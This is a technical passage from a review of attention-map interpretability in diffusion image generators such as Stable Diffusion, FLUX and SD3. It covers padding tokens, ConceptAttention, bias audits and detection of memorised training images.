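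Nouns don't necessarily have less influence than adjectives. In *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, Witteveen and Andrews (2022) made over 15,000 images by adding words to Stable Diffusion prompts while keeping the starting noise the same. On one measure, the average similarity to the original image was 0.66 after adding descriptive words, 0.51 after adding nouns and 0.47 after adding artists' names. Some lighting phrases, such as "ambient lighting", could change the content considerably, while others, such as "beautiful volumetric lighting", did little.

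Adding a noun to a prompt adds the noun's own vector and also changes the end token's vector, so a noun can have a large effect even if little of it comes through its own vector. DAAM's maps give a different impression, since an adjective's region is typically larger than its noun's. But the comparison is loose because many of the descriptive words were general ones, such as "minimalist", and adding nouns changed the text vectors far more than adding descriptive words did.

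### What keeps a memorised image together

A few prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce one of its training images almost exactly. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, collected 458 such prompts for version 1.4 and set different groups of text vectors to zero. They compared each result with the image from the unaltered prompt, using a copy-detection score where anything above 0.5 counts as a copy. The second column gives the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt.

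| Change to the text vectors | Similarity to the original image | Match with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| end token zeroed | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| padding replaced with copies of the end token | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| words and end token replaced with padding | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| words zeroed | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| padding zeroed | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Removing the words left the image close to the original, but removing the padding did not. Removing only the end token made almost no difference, because the padding contains dozens of near copies of it. In an experiment like the one by Yi and colleagues, Kim and No also found that exchanging only the end token between two prompts had no visible effect, while exchanging the padding as well changed the image to match the other prompt.

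They conclude that the words' vectors have surprisingly little influence on memorised images. There is reason for some caution about extending this to other images, because zeroing the words and zeroing the padding gave the same match with the prompt, 0.29 (second column). So the padding was essential for reproducing the training image, but not clearly more important than the words for drawing what the prompt described. Zeroing only the 70% of the padding nearest the end token also removed the copies, with a similarity of 0.10 and a prompt match of 0.31.

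Kim and No's appendix covers 1,500 ordinary prompts, but only to check that their remedies for memorisation do no harm. Zeroing 70% of the padding lowered the match with the prompt from 0.35 to 0.34. They didn't zero the words of ordinary prompts, so the contrast between 0.42 and 0.07 applies only to memorised ones.

Yi and colleagues ran this test on ordinary prompts. The BLIP-VQA score fell from 0.90 to 0.75 when they zeroed the words, and to 0.54 when they zeroed the end token and all the padding. Both groups matter, but the end token and padding matter more, at least for a collection with many very short prompts.

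Yu and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting that masking the words changes an image considerably, while masking the same number of padding tokens has a negligible effect. Words for objects, actions and descriptions mattered more than other words. But masking five of 70 padding tokens leaves 65 others with much the same content, so the padding as a whole could still matter more than the words, even if a word's vector matters more than any one padding token's.

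### Padding in Stable Diffusion 2

In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested six generators and found that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL effectively ignore the padding. To remove a token's content, they replaced its vector with one from a prompt consisting only of padding. They generated 5,000 images for each model and condition, using 500 prompts with ten starting noises each.

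In Stable Diffusion 2, removing the content of the padding hardly changed the images. The sets of images made with and without it differed by 0.02, on a measure where 0 means no difference. Keeping only the padding gave 31.09, and those images matched the prompts almost as badly as images made with no prompt content.

Toker and colleagues suggest that padding stays empty when the text encoder is frozen, or not updated, while the generator trains. In two systems whose text encoders were trained with the generator, including an early model by Rombach and colleagues, the padding contained useful information. In FLUX, the padding starts empty but picks up information while the image forms.

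Toker and colleagues didn't test Stable Diffusion 1, which also has a frozen encoder but pads prompts differently. It fills the unused positions by repeating the end token, while the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2 fills them with a neutral token, an exclamation mark, according to Kim and No. The padding vectors in Stable Diffusion 2 are then clearly different from the end token's. The two results are compatible because a frozen encoder may leave ordinary padding empty, but the padding in Stable Diffusion 1 consists of the token that CLIP learned to use as a summary.

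Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1 for DAAM's coverage figures and Stable Diffusion 2 for the ACL paper, so influence through the padding is mainly a problem for the older results, while influence through the end token affects both. When Toker and colleagues kept only the end token's content in Stable Diffusion 2, the images' CLIP similarity to the prompts was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. CLIP similarity is a coarse score, and the images may well have lost details, but most of the subject matter evidently survived without any content from the words' own vectors, which are the only ones a word's map covers.

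### Late steps improve the outline but hardly affect the image

Yi and colleagues also removed the text partway through denoising. They generated 30,000 images from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 steps, and in the last steps they used only the prediction the model makes without a prompt. The table compares these images with ones that used the prompt at every step. Similarity is the CLIP similarity between the two images, and the last column is the average difference between their pixels.

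| Steps without text | Similarity | Pixel difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| last 10 | 0.998 | 0.011 |
| last 20 | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| last 30 | 0.971 | 0.043 |
| last 40 | 0.838 | 0.087 |
| all 50 | 0.539 | 0.195 |

Removing the prompt for the last 20 steps barely changes the image. The result was similar for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DPM-Solver, a setup close to the ACL paper's, where removing the text from the last ten of 25 steps gave a similarity of 0.998.

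DAAM does not adjust for this. The weights at each location add up to 1 in every step, so the last 20 of 50 steps supply 40% of DAAM's total weight. But both Tang et al. and Marcos-Manchón et al. found that including these steps helps outline objects.

Both findings make sense if late maps mostly reflect a picture that has already formed. By the late steps, the dog's image features are fairly clean, and the key for "dog" matches them well. This gives a sharp map, just as the key for "mouth" matched the monkey's mouth in an image made without that word. So steps in which the word has almost no influence can produce a better outline, and a higher segmentation score isn't evidence that a map is more faithful.

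One could check this by removing the text from the last 20 steps and still computing the maps for those steps from the image's queries. The maps would probably outline the objects as well as before, even though the words could no longer affect the image.

Maps from the early steps are rougher, but the prompt has most of its effect during those steps. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses early maps to predict the quality of the finished image, and reports that failed objects often have scattered or unstable maps from the start. Early maps therefore contain information about the outcome, but this doesn't show that they cause it. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* takes DAAM as its baseline but displays the maps step by step, so a user can look at the early ones separately.

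The similarity of 0.996 is an average over whole captions and may hide differences between words. Stable Diffusion forms shapes first and fills in textures later, so an adjective such as "rusty" might stay influential longer than a noun or a numeral. Yi and colleagues removed the whole prompt at once, so they couldn't compare how long individual words stay influential.

### Vectors the model has never seen

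Most of these experiments give the U-Net inputs that never occurred in its training, such as a row of zero vectors or words from one prompt with end tokens from another. The image might then change because the input is unusual, even if the missing vectors contained nothing important.

Zero vectors shrink the other tokens' contributions to the output. A zero vector produces a key of zeros, so the token scores 0 at every location, which still gets it some weight. It also produces a value of zeros, so the token adds nothing to the output. In the earlier "red car" example, the exponentials for the start token, "red" and "car" added up to about 158.5. Sixty zeroed tokens would add 60 to that total and take 27% of the weight, so the other tokens' contributions would shrink by 27%. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to avoid this kind of shrinkage.

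Yi and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also replaced vectors with random noise. When they replaced the vectors for the words, the BLIP-VQA score was similar with zeros (0.75) and noise (0.77). When they replaced those for the end tokens, it was 0.54 with zeros but only 0.36 with noise. Some of the damage from replacing the end tokens must come from the replacement itself, so neither score isolates what the end tokens contribute.

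The objection is strongest when the change badly degrades the image, as it did when Kim and No zeroed the padding, and much weaker when the image stays nearly the same. If a model produces nearly the same picture after a strange change to its input, the part that changed can't have been essential. The finding that images often keep their subject without the words' vectors is therefore fairly secure, but the exact importance of the padding remains uncertain.

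Toker and colleagues reduce the problem by using padding vectors from a real but empty prompt. The problem barely affects the timing result, because Stable Diffusion already makes a prediction without the prompt at every step.

### Measuring a word's effect directly

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, found a way to map a word's effect without using attention or gradients. They take an image and its caption, add noise to the image, and let the model predict that noise twice, once with the full caption and once with the word left out. Where the two predictions differ, the word matters. Repeating this at many noise levels gives

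iⱼ = ½ ∫ E[ (ε̂(x | c) − ε̂(x | w, c))ⱼ² ] dα

Here w is the word, c is the rest of the caption, x is the noisy image, and ε̂ is the predicted noise. The subscript j selects one location, E is the average over random noise, and the integral adds up the results over noise levels α. If the model predicted the noise as well as possible, the expression would equal the information that the word provides about that location beyond the rest of the caption. Real models only come close to that optimum, so the result is an estimate.

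Kong and colleagues show one example in which changing a word altered the image and one in which it had little effect. Their measure reflected the difference, but the attention maps did not. They also report that their measure locates adjectives, adverbs and verbs better than attention does, although neither method matches object outlines exactly. These results weaken the claim that attention is the most feasible method, because their measure needs only ordinary predictions.

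A word can get a low score because the rest of the caption implies it. In "a striped zebra", leaving out "striped" may change nothing, since the model draws stripes anyway. The low score correctly reflects what the word caused, but it could surprise someone who wanted to know which region the word describes. *DiffusionPID* (2024) extends the approach by separating what a word contributes alone, what it shares with another word, and what arises only from the two together. "Hot" and "dog" in "hot dog" would be an example of the last kind.

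### A test for each part of speech

A faithful comparison of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words would have to separate a word's direct effect from its effect through other tokens. It could work like this:

1. Choose captions in which each part of speech appears about equally often near the start and near the end. Otherwise CLIP's one-way mask would distort the comparison.
2. Pick a replacement of the same kind for each word, such as "blue" for "red" or "three" for "two". This keeps the number of tokens the same and gives the model vectors of a familiar kind.
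3. At every denoising step, run the U-Net again from the same latent with only the word's own vector exchanged. The change in the predicted noise at each location is the direct effect.
4. Run it once more with the replacement already in the prompt before encoding, so that the later words, the end token and the padding change too. This gives the total effect.
5. Compare both effects with the DAAM map for that word and with the maps for the other words in the caption.

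Tang and colleagues gave up on changing the prompt because the layout changed too. Starting from the same latent keeps the layout from drifting between the two predictions. Liu and Zhang measured the effects of verbs in a video generator in a similar way. For a ten-word caption, steps 3 and 4 add 20 passes to the usual two, so the test takes about eleven times as much computation as making the image, which is practical for a few thousand captions.

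The other words' maps provide a control, which the human ratings lacked. If the map for "man" predicts the effect of "running" as well as the map for "running" does, the verb's map contains no information specific to the verb. Keeping the denoising steps separate would also show whether some parts of speech affect the image later than others.

A second test could adapt a method that *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes for models that answer questions about pictures. The method ranks the parts of the input by their supposed importance, removes them in up to 20 groups, and checks how quickly the answer changes. For DAAM, one could block a word's weight first in the brightest twentieth of its map, then in the next twentieth, and so on. If the map is faithful, most of the word's direct effect should disappear early.

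The swapped prompts suggest that a noun's map could outline its object almost perfectly and still show only a small part of the noun's effect on the image. This could happen if nouns act mainly through the end token. If adjectives act more through their own vectors, their maps might reflect their effects more faithfully, even though they look less tidy.

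## Do the findings hold for newer image generators?

Some of the findings hold. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the map for a noun still falls mostly on the object it names. But no study seems to have compared nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words in these models. Several explanations of the older results also relied on CLIP or the U-Net.

### Joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are diffusion transformers, which have neither a U-Net nor separate cross-attention layers. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes their replacement, a joint attention layer that puts the text tokens and image locations into one sequence, where every member can draw on every other. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the sequence has 4,429 members: 4,096 for a 64×64 grid of image locations, 77 for CLIP text vectors and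 256 for text vectors from T5, a larger language model.

FLUX.1 takes its text tokens from T5 alone. It uses CLIP only for a single summary vector, which helps set how each layer rescales its features. CLIP can therefore influence the whole picture without appearing in any attention map.

The text vectors also change between layers. In Stable Diffusion 1, every cross-attention layer uses the same 77 vectors. In a joint layer, the text tokens also take in information from the image, and the next layer receives the updated vectors. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes text and image as two parallel streams that the network updates from layer to layer. After ten layers, the vector for "dog" may contain information about the half-formed dog and the grass around it, so its map may no longer show the effect of the word alone.

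### The block that replaces the cross-attention map

The joint attention matrix has one row per query and one column per key. Sorting both into image and text gives four blocks:

| | Image keys | Text keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image queries | image locations draw on one another, as in self-attention | image locations draw on the prompt, as in cross-attention |
| Text queries | text tokens draw on the image (new) | text tokens draw on one another |

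The block with image queries and text keys corresponds to the old cross-attention map. One of its columns, reshaped into a grid, is the map for one token. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) treats this block as equivalent to the U-Net's cross-attention. (Shin and colleagues label it "T2I", but most other papers label it "I2T".)

It isn't quite equivalent, because softmax now runs over the image keys as well. In Stable Diffusion 1, the weights of the 77 tokens add up to 1 at every location, whereas in a joint layer the text tokens' weights add up to 1 minus the total weight of the image keys. In the earlier "red car" example, the exponentials for the text tokens added up to 158.52, and "car" had a weight of 0.047. If the image keys contributed another 158.52, the weight of "car" would fall to 0.023 with no change in its score. A dark spot in a word's map can therefore mean that the location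 attended mainly to other parts of the image.

The block with text queries and image keys also yields maps, but Shin and colleagues found them less accurate in most layers of FLUX.1. They point out that each text token in this block has to divide a total weight of 1 among the image locations, so a large object gets less weight at each location.

### Only some layers tie words to places

DAAM adds up the attention maps from every layer, which looks like a poor choice for the newer models. Shin and colleagues compared the maps for 100 prompts with outlines from a segmentation model and found that the earliest and latest layers were consistently noisy, so they kept only the best five layers of each model. The newer models' maps were better localised than SDXL's, but larger models produced noisier ones.

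In Stable Diffusion 3, *Seg4Diff* found a few layers, notably the ninth, in which text tokens have unusually long value vectors. Blurring the image-to-text maps in such layers produced images that clearly didn't match the prompt, while blurring them in other layers changed little. This is good evidence that the maps in the layers with long value vectors matter, since blurring changes them directly. But the experiment blurred the maps of all tokens together, so it can't show what any one word contributes.

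### Attention to tokens that aren't in the prompt

In Stable Diffusion 1, the start token takes most of the attention, and newer models show a similar pattern. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* recorded which tokens attracted the most attention in Stable Diffusion 3, and 47,999 of the 48,000 records were of text tokens rather than image locations.

In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is also a chat model. The system wraps each prompt in a chat template, and five tokens from the end of the template reach the image generator. On 553 short prompts, these five tokens received 76% of the attention that image locations gave to text. On much longer prompts, averaging 82 tokens, their share was 29%, but each still received about seven times as much attention as the average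 prompt token.

Like the padding in FLUX, the template tokens contain little about the prompt when they leave the encoder. When Li and colleagues swapped these tokens between prompts, each image still matched its own prompt. According to their analysis, the prompt's content enters the image in the first layer and moves from the image to the template tokens in the second, and later layers read it from those tokens.

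Li and colleagues conclude that the attention heads that attend most to the prompt's words have little causal effect. Removing a quarter of all heads, starting with those, lowered accuracy on the short prompts by only 1.4 points. But they removed the heads only in late denoising steps, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt hardly matters by then. This result alone therefore doesn't show that such heads are unimportant in early steps, though Li and colleagues also draw on other interventions. If they are right, the heads that attend most to "apple" may be among the worst places to look for the word's effect.

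### ConceptAttention

OVAM made maps for words outside the prompt by storing the image's queries and exchanging the text. That doesn't carry over directly to FLUX, because the text vectors depend on the image and the image depends on them. Adding "mouth" to the prompt would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this by sending extra vectors through the network that can read the image but can't affect it:

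1. The user lists some concepts of one token each, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". T5 turns each into a starting vector.
2. In every joint layer with separate weights for text and image, the layer's text matrices compute a query, a key and a value for each concept.
3. The concepts draw on the image locations and on one another. The image and the prompt ignore the concepts, so the picture stays the same.
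4. The layer updates the concept vectors as it would update the prompt's vectors and passes them on.
5. At each image location, the method compares the layer's output for that location with its output for each concept. Softmax across the concepts turns the results into shares, and the final map averages these over layers.

For outputs oₓ at the image locations and o꜀ for the concepts, the map in one layer is

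softmax(oₓ · o꜀ᵀ)

If a location's output has a dot product of 3 with "dog" and 1 with "grass", "dog" gets 0.88 and "grass" gets 0.12. An ordinary attention map would use the attention weights instead.

Helbling and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using FLUX.1 [schnell]. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images, most with one central object. From PASCAL VOC, they used 930 images with one class of object and a set of 1,449 that includes images with several classes. The table gives the mIoU in per cent.

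| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | VOC, one class | VOC, several classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 45.01 | not reported |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| raw cross-attention | FLUX | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DINO self-attention | DINO | 69.44 | 64.33 | not reported |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

FLUX's raw maps do worse than DAAM on SDXL in the first test, so the old method works no better on the newer generator. ConceptAttention does much better than both. But DINO, a vision model whose attention map doesn't depend on any word, comes within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. Scores on that test depend mostly on finding the main object. Images with several classes are a better test of whether a map is specific to its word, and ConceptAttention's lead is largest on those.

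Helbling and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to comparing outputs instead of weights. With everything else unchanged, the score was 59.90% with the weights and 71.04% with the outputs. Comparing the value vectors alone gave only about 30%. Letting the concepts draw on one another also helped, since the score fell to 61.96% when they could draw only on the image. They suspect that this interaction pushes the concepts apart, so that two of them don't mark the same thing.

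Another likely reason is that a location's output already mixes in content from the other locations it draws on. Two patches of the same dog that draw on each other have similar outputs, which evens out the map.

Outputs aren't always better than attention weights, though. Kukleva and colleagues compared the two in the video generator Mochi, using longer descriptions and no list of concepts for the rest of the scene. The brightest point fell on the right object in 68.9% of cases with attention weights and 64.8% with outputs.

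Like OVAM's map for "mouth", ConceptAttention's maps show where a picture matches a concept, not what a word in the prompt did.

### Maps that favor the likelier object

When several words refer to objects in the same image, some get stronger attention maps than they should. Zhou and colleagues traced part of this imbalance to how well the model recognises each object. Their method, ELBO-T2IAlign, measures this using the model's likelihood bound and corrects the maps accordingly.

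A diffusion model can't easily calculate how probable an image is given a text. Its error in predicting noise, averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, nevertheless gives a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. A smaller error means a higher bound. Zhou and colleagues add noise to a picture, let the model predict it once for each object's name, and give each name a score

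S = γʳ

Here r runs from 0 for the name with the smallest error to 1 for the name with the largest. With the usual γ of 1/3, the best-recognised object scores 1 and the worst-recognised scores 1/3.

They then raise the values in each word's map, which is scaled from 0 to 1, to a power that depends on S, in order to strengthen the maps of poorly recognised objects. The paper prints this power as 1/S. If S is 1/3, the power is 3, which lowers a value of 0.5 to 0.125. A power of 1/3 would raise it to 0.79, as intended, so either the exponent or the score is presumably inverted in print.

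The table shows the mIoU in per cent before and after the correction.

| Model | PASCAL VOC, before | after | ADE20K, before | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.57 | 68.15 | 22.66 | 26.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 67.60 | 69.04 | 23.41 | 26.32 |
| SDXL | 57.72 | 58.40 | 17.87 | 19.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 51.17 | 51.74 | 22.54 | 25.01 |

The correction helps most on ADE20K, where more kinds of object compete. It helps both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the older models, so the imbalance between words isn't unique to the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores lower on PASCAL VOC before correction, which may partly reflect the method, since it weights all of that model's layers equally but uses hand-picked weights for the older models.

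Zhou and colleagues blame uneven training data. They counted object names in 16 million samples from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and classed the objects as rare, common or frequent. On ADE20K, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 18.9% for rare objects, 23.2% for common ones and 25.6% for frequent ones. But on COCO, common objects scored higher than frequent ones, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. The correction raised the score for every group, though rare objects gained the least on COCO.

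The correction can only adjust a map that already responds to the object. In one photograph, the map for "glass" didn't respond to a glass on a table at all, so the method couldn't recover it.

### Maps for things that aren't there

A map can also highlight a region for an object that isn't in the picture. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Hallucinations* by making DAAM maps with Stable Diffusion 2 for photographs from ImageNet-Segmentation, using the name of either the object in the photograph or something absent. The mIoU was 65.71% with the right name and 59.49% with the wrong one, so the absent concept's map outlined the object almost as well as the right word's map did.

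(The first figure is 18 points above the one Helbling and colleagues report for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2 on the same dataset. Mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also differs by more than ten points, so the two groups must have run DAAM differently.)

Bilgiç and colleagues explain the false maps by the similarity between text vectors. They compared CLIP-style vectors for all pairs of 1,000 object names and found an average cosine similarity of 0.59, where 0 would mean that two names had nothing in common. Any vector b for an absent object can be split into a part along the vector a for the object that is present and a remainder:

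b = cos θ · a + b⊥

Here a and b have length 1, θ is the angle between them, and b⊥ is at right angles to a. If a map V depends linearly on the text vector, then

V(b) = cos θ · V(a) + V(b⊥)

With a cosine of 0.6, the map for "sheep" on a picture of a dog contains the dog's map at 60% strength. A relative threshold, like the one in DAAM, removes even that difference in strength, so the two words get the same region if the rest of the "sheep" map is small. The derivation is only approximate for DAAM because softmax isn't linear.

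Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), removes the shared part. For each concept, a language model lists 40 related concepts, including look-alikes and things that often appear in the same scenes. OSP finds the related key most similar to the concept's key, subtracts the overlap from the concept's key, and repeats this with what is left. Suppose the key for "dog" is (1, 0) and the key for "sheep" is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the overlap changes the "sheep" key to (0, 0.8). At a location whose query is (1, 0), the score for "sheep" then falls from 0.6 to 0.

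The effect on DAAM was small. The mIoU rose by 0.63 points for present objects and fell by 0.46 for absent ones, so the maps for absent objects still outlined the wrong thing nearly as well as before. AUROC, which here measures how reliably the maps for present objects are brighter than those for absent ones, rose from 83.07% to 85.48%.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and Stable Diffusion 2, but no diffusion transformer. ConceptAttention might have a similar problem. If the user lists "sheep", "grass" and "sky" for a picture of a dog on a lawn, softmax has to divide the dog's region among those three words, and "sheep" will probably get the largest share.

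### Parts of speech in the newer models

Evidence on parts of speech in diffusion transformers is piecemeal. It includes verb maps from Flux Kontext, tests of number words, and work on stop words by Kukleva and colleagues, which comes closest to comparing parts of speech. Of the tokens that attracted a lot of evenly spread attention, about 10% were color words and another 10% were other content words. When a color word's attention is spread this way, the word no longer helps distinguish the red car from the white one. Adding unrelated color words to the description drew the surplus attention away from the original color word in about 89% of these cases.

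Kukleva and colleagues also tested the method on photographs with different kinds of description. It reached an mIoU of 63.3% when the description included a word for color, size or material, compared with 49.8% for plain descriptions and 51.3% for descriptions that gave a location. Adjectives therefore don't seem to prevent the method from finding an object. But the method averages the maps of several words, and the objects in some groups may be easier to find than in others, so the scores are weak evidence about an adjective's own map.

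Whether the older findings should carry over depends on what produced them:

| Finding in Stable Diffusion 1 or 2 | Depends on | In newer generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier words can't draw on later ones | CLIP's mask | no longer true of T5 |
| The end token and padding can supply much of the content | CLIP's summary token and, in version 1, the way it pads prompts | other tokens can take this role, such as the template in Qwen-Image |
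| Coarse layers favor object words and fine layers favor appearance words | the U-Net's grids | Stable Diffusion 3 has only one grid size |
| A word's weight depends on the other tokens' scores | softmax | still true, and image locations now compete too |
| Verbs have larger regions than their subjects and objects | unknown | apparently untested |

The change of encoder probably matters most for adjectives. T5 processes text in both directions, so its vector for "red" can depend on the noun that follows, and the map for "red" could match that noun's region more closely. Joint attention also lets the prompt's tokens attend to one another, but Shin and colleagues found that each token mostly attends to itself. Generators that use a chat model as encoder may bring back the old limit, where an adjective's vector can't depend on a later noun, since such models usually process text from left to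 right.

Pronouns would make a useful first test. Their maps weren't clearly better than chance in sentences like the one about the ant and the leaf, and CLIP's mask could explain why. T5 has no such mask, so if the maps from a generator that uses T5 were no better, the mask couldn't be the reason.

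## What can the maps tell someone who audits a generator?

Attention maps can help an auditor detect images that a generator has copied from its training data, and they can give early warning that an image is going wrong. They have been less useful for measuring social bias.

A map is a useful signal if it reliably correlates with some outcome, even if it doesn't faithfully explain what caused that outcome. An auditor can check the correlation by comparing maps with finished images.

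### Prompts that differ by one gender word

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) took captions containing "person" or "people" and made two more versions of each, one about women and one about men. It did the same with prompts about professions by adding "female" or "male". Three versions of Stable Diffusion then made an image from each prompt, using the same starting noise for the neutral, female and male forms of a prompt.

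Images for the neutral prompts were consistently more similar to those for men than to those for women. The objects around the person changed too. Wu and colleagues calculated a bias score for each object by dividing its appearances in the images for men by its appearances in the images for men and women together. A score of 0.5 means no difference. In one set of images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, "baseball team" scored 0.91, "child" 0.31 and "salad" 0.22.

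They used DAAM to sort these objects by their relation to the prompt. A separate model detected and outlined the objects in each image. An object counted as "guided" if more than 70% of its outline lay inside the map of some noun in the prompt (25% for people).

| Named in the prompt? | Inside a noun's map? | Typical objects | Did frequencies differ by gender? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | guitar, umbrella | not in most datasets |
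| yes | no | park, church | not in most datasets |
| no | yes | shirt, microphone | in all datasets |
| no | no | crowd, tree | in all datasets |

A fifth group contained nouns with no matching object, such as "day", and it also showed no significant difference in most datasets.

The objects that differ can be told apart from those that don't by whether the prompt names them, which an auditor can check without an attention map. DAAM supplies only the second column, which doesn't affect the result. That column may also be weak evidence of guidance. A shirt will usually lie inside the map for "woman" because the woman is wearing it, whether or not that word influenced the shirt.

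The finding that named objects don't differ is also weaker than it looks, because the smaller collections may have had too few images to reveal a difference. COCO, the exception that did show one, supplied 51,219 sets of prompts, about three times as many as the next largest collection.

The detector also makes errors. In a sample of 100 images, the detector and human judges both found only 227 of the 346 nouns in the prompts. In one dataset, "cocktail dress" had a bias score of 1, meaning that it appeared only in images of men.

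The good evidence comes from changing only the gender word and comparing the images, which shows that the word affected the surroundings. The test covers only the maps of nouns, and Wu and colleagues didn't examine properties such as an object's color or shape.

### Overlap between "gender" and an occupation

In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) tried to measure bias from the maps themselves. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 100 images for each of 20 occupations, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". With OVAM, which can map words outside the prompt, they made one map for the occupation and one for the word "gender". They kept the brightest 30% of each map and calculated the IoU between the two regions. They take a high IoU to mean that the model has entangled the occupation with gender.

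They compared this with the usual approach of counting people in the outputs. The gender gap in the table is the difference between the shares of images that CLIP classified as male and female.

| Method | Gender gap | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 |

FairDiffusion balances the outputs by varying the demographic words in the prompt. It greatly reduced the gap but slightly increased the overlap, and it did so for 19 of the 20 occupations. BiasMap, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, adjusts the latent during generation to push the two maps apart. It did the reverse, cutting the overlap by 41% but leaving most of the gender gap. (It did more for race, where the gap fell from 0.82 to 0.38.)

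Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that balanced outputs can hide bias inside the model. That is possible, but their figures don't establish that overlap measures bias. Journalists had almost no gender gap, at 0.02, but the third-highest overlap, at 0.434. Mechanics had a gap of 0.88 and the lowest overlap, at 0.175. The correlation between gap and overlap is about −0.3, which isn't clearly different from zero with only 20 occupations.

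The maps could also overlap for more ordinary reasons. The prompts ask for a face, so both words have the same main subject to match. In the text used to make the maps, "gender" comes after the occupation, so CLIP's one-way mask lets the vector for "gender" include information about "nurse". Chakraborty and colleagues also found that words with more similar text vectors had more overlap. They present this as support for their measure, but it also means some of the overlap could come from the text encoder alone.

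Overlap has no direction either, so unlike counting, it can't show whether the model associates nurses with women or with men. For a single image, it could still show whether the model draws the occupation in the face or in the clothes and tools. In one example with an architect, BiasMap moved the occupation's map from the face to objects associated with the job.

The results for combining BiasMap with FairDiffusion need particular caution. The main results give a mean IoU of 0.189 for gender, but the figures for the individual occupations average 0.303. The paper also prints identical gaps for gender and race in every occupation, which is presumably a copying error. All of these tests used nouns.

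### Attention that gives away a copied image

Copied images are easier to audit because an auditor can compare the output with the training image. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, studied prompts known to reproduce training images. With ordinary prompts, the start token took a large share of the attention, and that share grew towards the end of generation. With memorised prompts, much of the attention went instead to a few "trigger" tokens, which could be words, the end token or padding.

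Their detection rule uses the entropy of the attention across tokens:

E = −Σᵢ āᵢ log āᵢ

Here āᵢ is the average attention on token i over all layers, attention heads and locations. Late in the process, attention is concentrated on a few tokens for memorised prompts but on just one for ordinary images, so memorised prompts have higher entropy. With five tokens, the entropy is 0.39 if the start token has a weight of 0.92 and the others 0.02 each, and 1.61 if all five have 0.20. The rule could therefore miss a memorised prompt whose attention went almost entirely to one trigger token.

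Ren and colleagues average E over the last fifth of the denoising steps, then add the average change in the entropy of the end and padding tokens since the first step. They report that attention to these tokens falls more slowly for memorised prompts, so it is odd that they add this change instead of subtracting it.

A faster rule for detecting memorised prompts uses the attention entropy in a single layer at the first step. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random memorised prompt above a random ordinary one.

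| Rule | Model | AUROC | Memorised prompts caught at 3% false alarms | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| last fifth of steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.9998 | 99.7% | 1.7 |
| last fifth of steps | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.9783 | 88.1% | 4.2 |
| first step only | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.9933 | 98.0% | 0.1 |
| first step only | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.9968 | 97.7% | 0.3 |

The scores are excellent, but the test may have been easy. GPT-4 wrote the 500 ordinary prompts, while the memorised ones came from captions in the training data. The two groups may differ in length and style, and a prompt's length changes how much padding it has.

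Ren and colleagues also tested whether changing the attention affects memorisation. Hiding the end and padding tokens and multiplying the start token's score by 1.1 to 1.25 lowered the similarity to the training images from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. This fits the later finding that memorised images depend on padding.

In another test, they removed tokens one at a time, starting with those that received the least attention. Memorised images hardly changed even with 60% of the tokens removed, but ordinary images changed much sooner. Attention therefore seems a reasonable guide to which tokens matter for a memorised image. It is a poorer guide for ordinary images, although almost any change to the input can alter their layout.

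The rule doesn't depend on parts of speech, and Ren and colleagues don't report which kinds of word act as triggers. When many training captions share a template, the triggers tend to be the words common to those captions. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) replaces Ren and colleagues' fixed way of redistributing attention with a method that looks for unusual attention spikes in each prompt.

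### Finding the copied part

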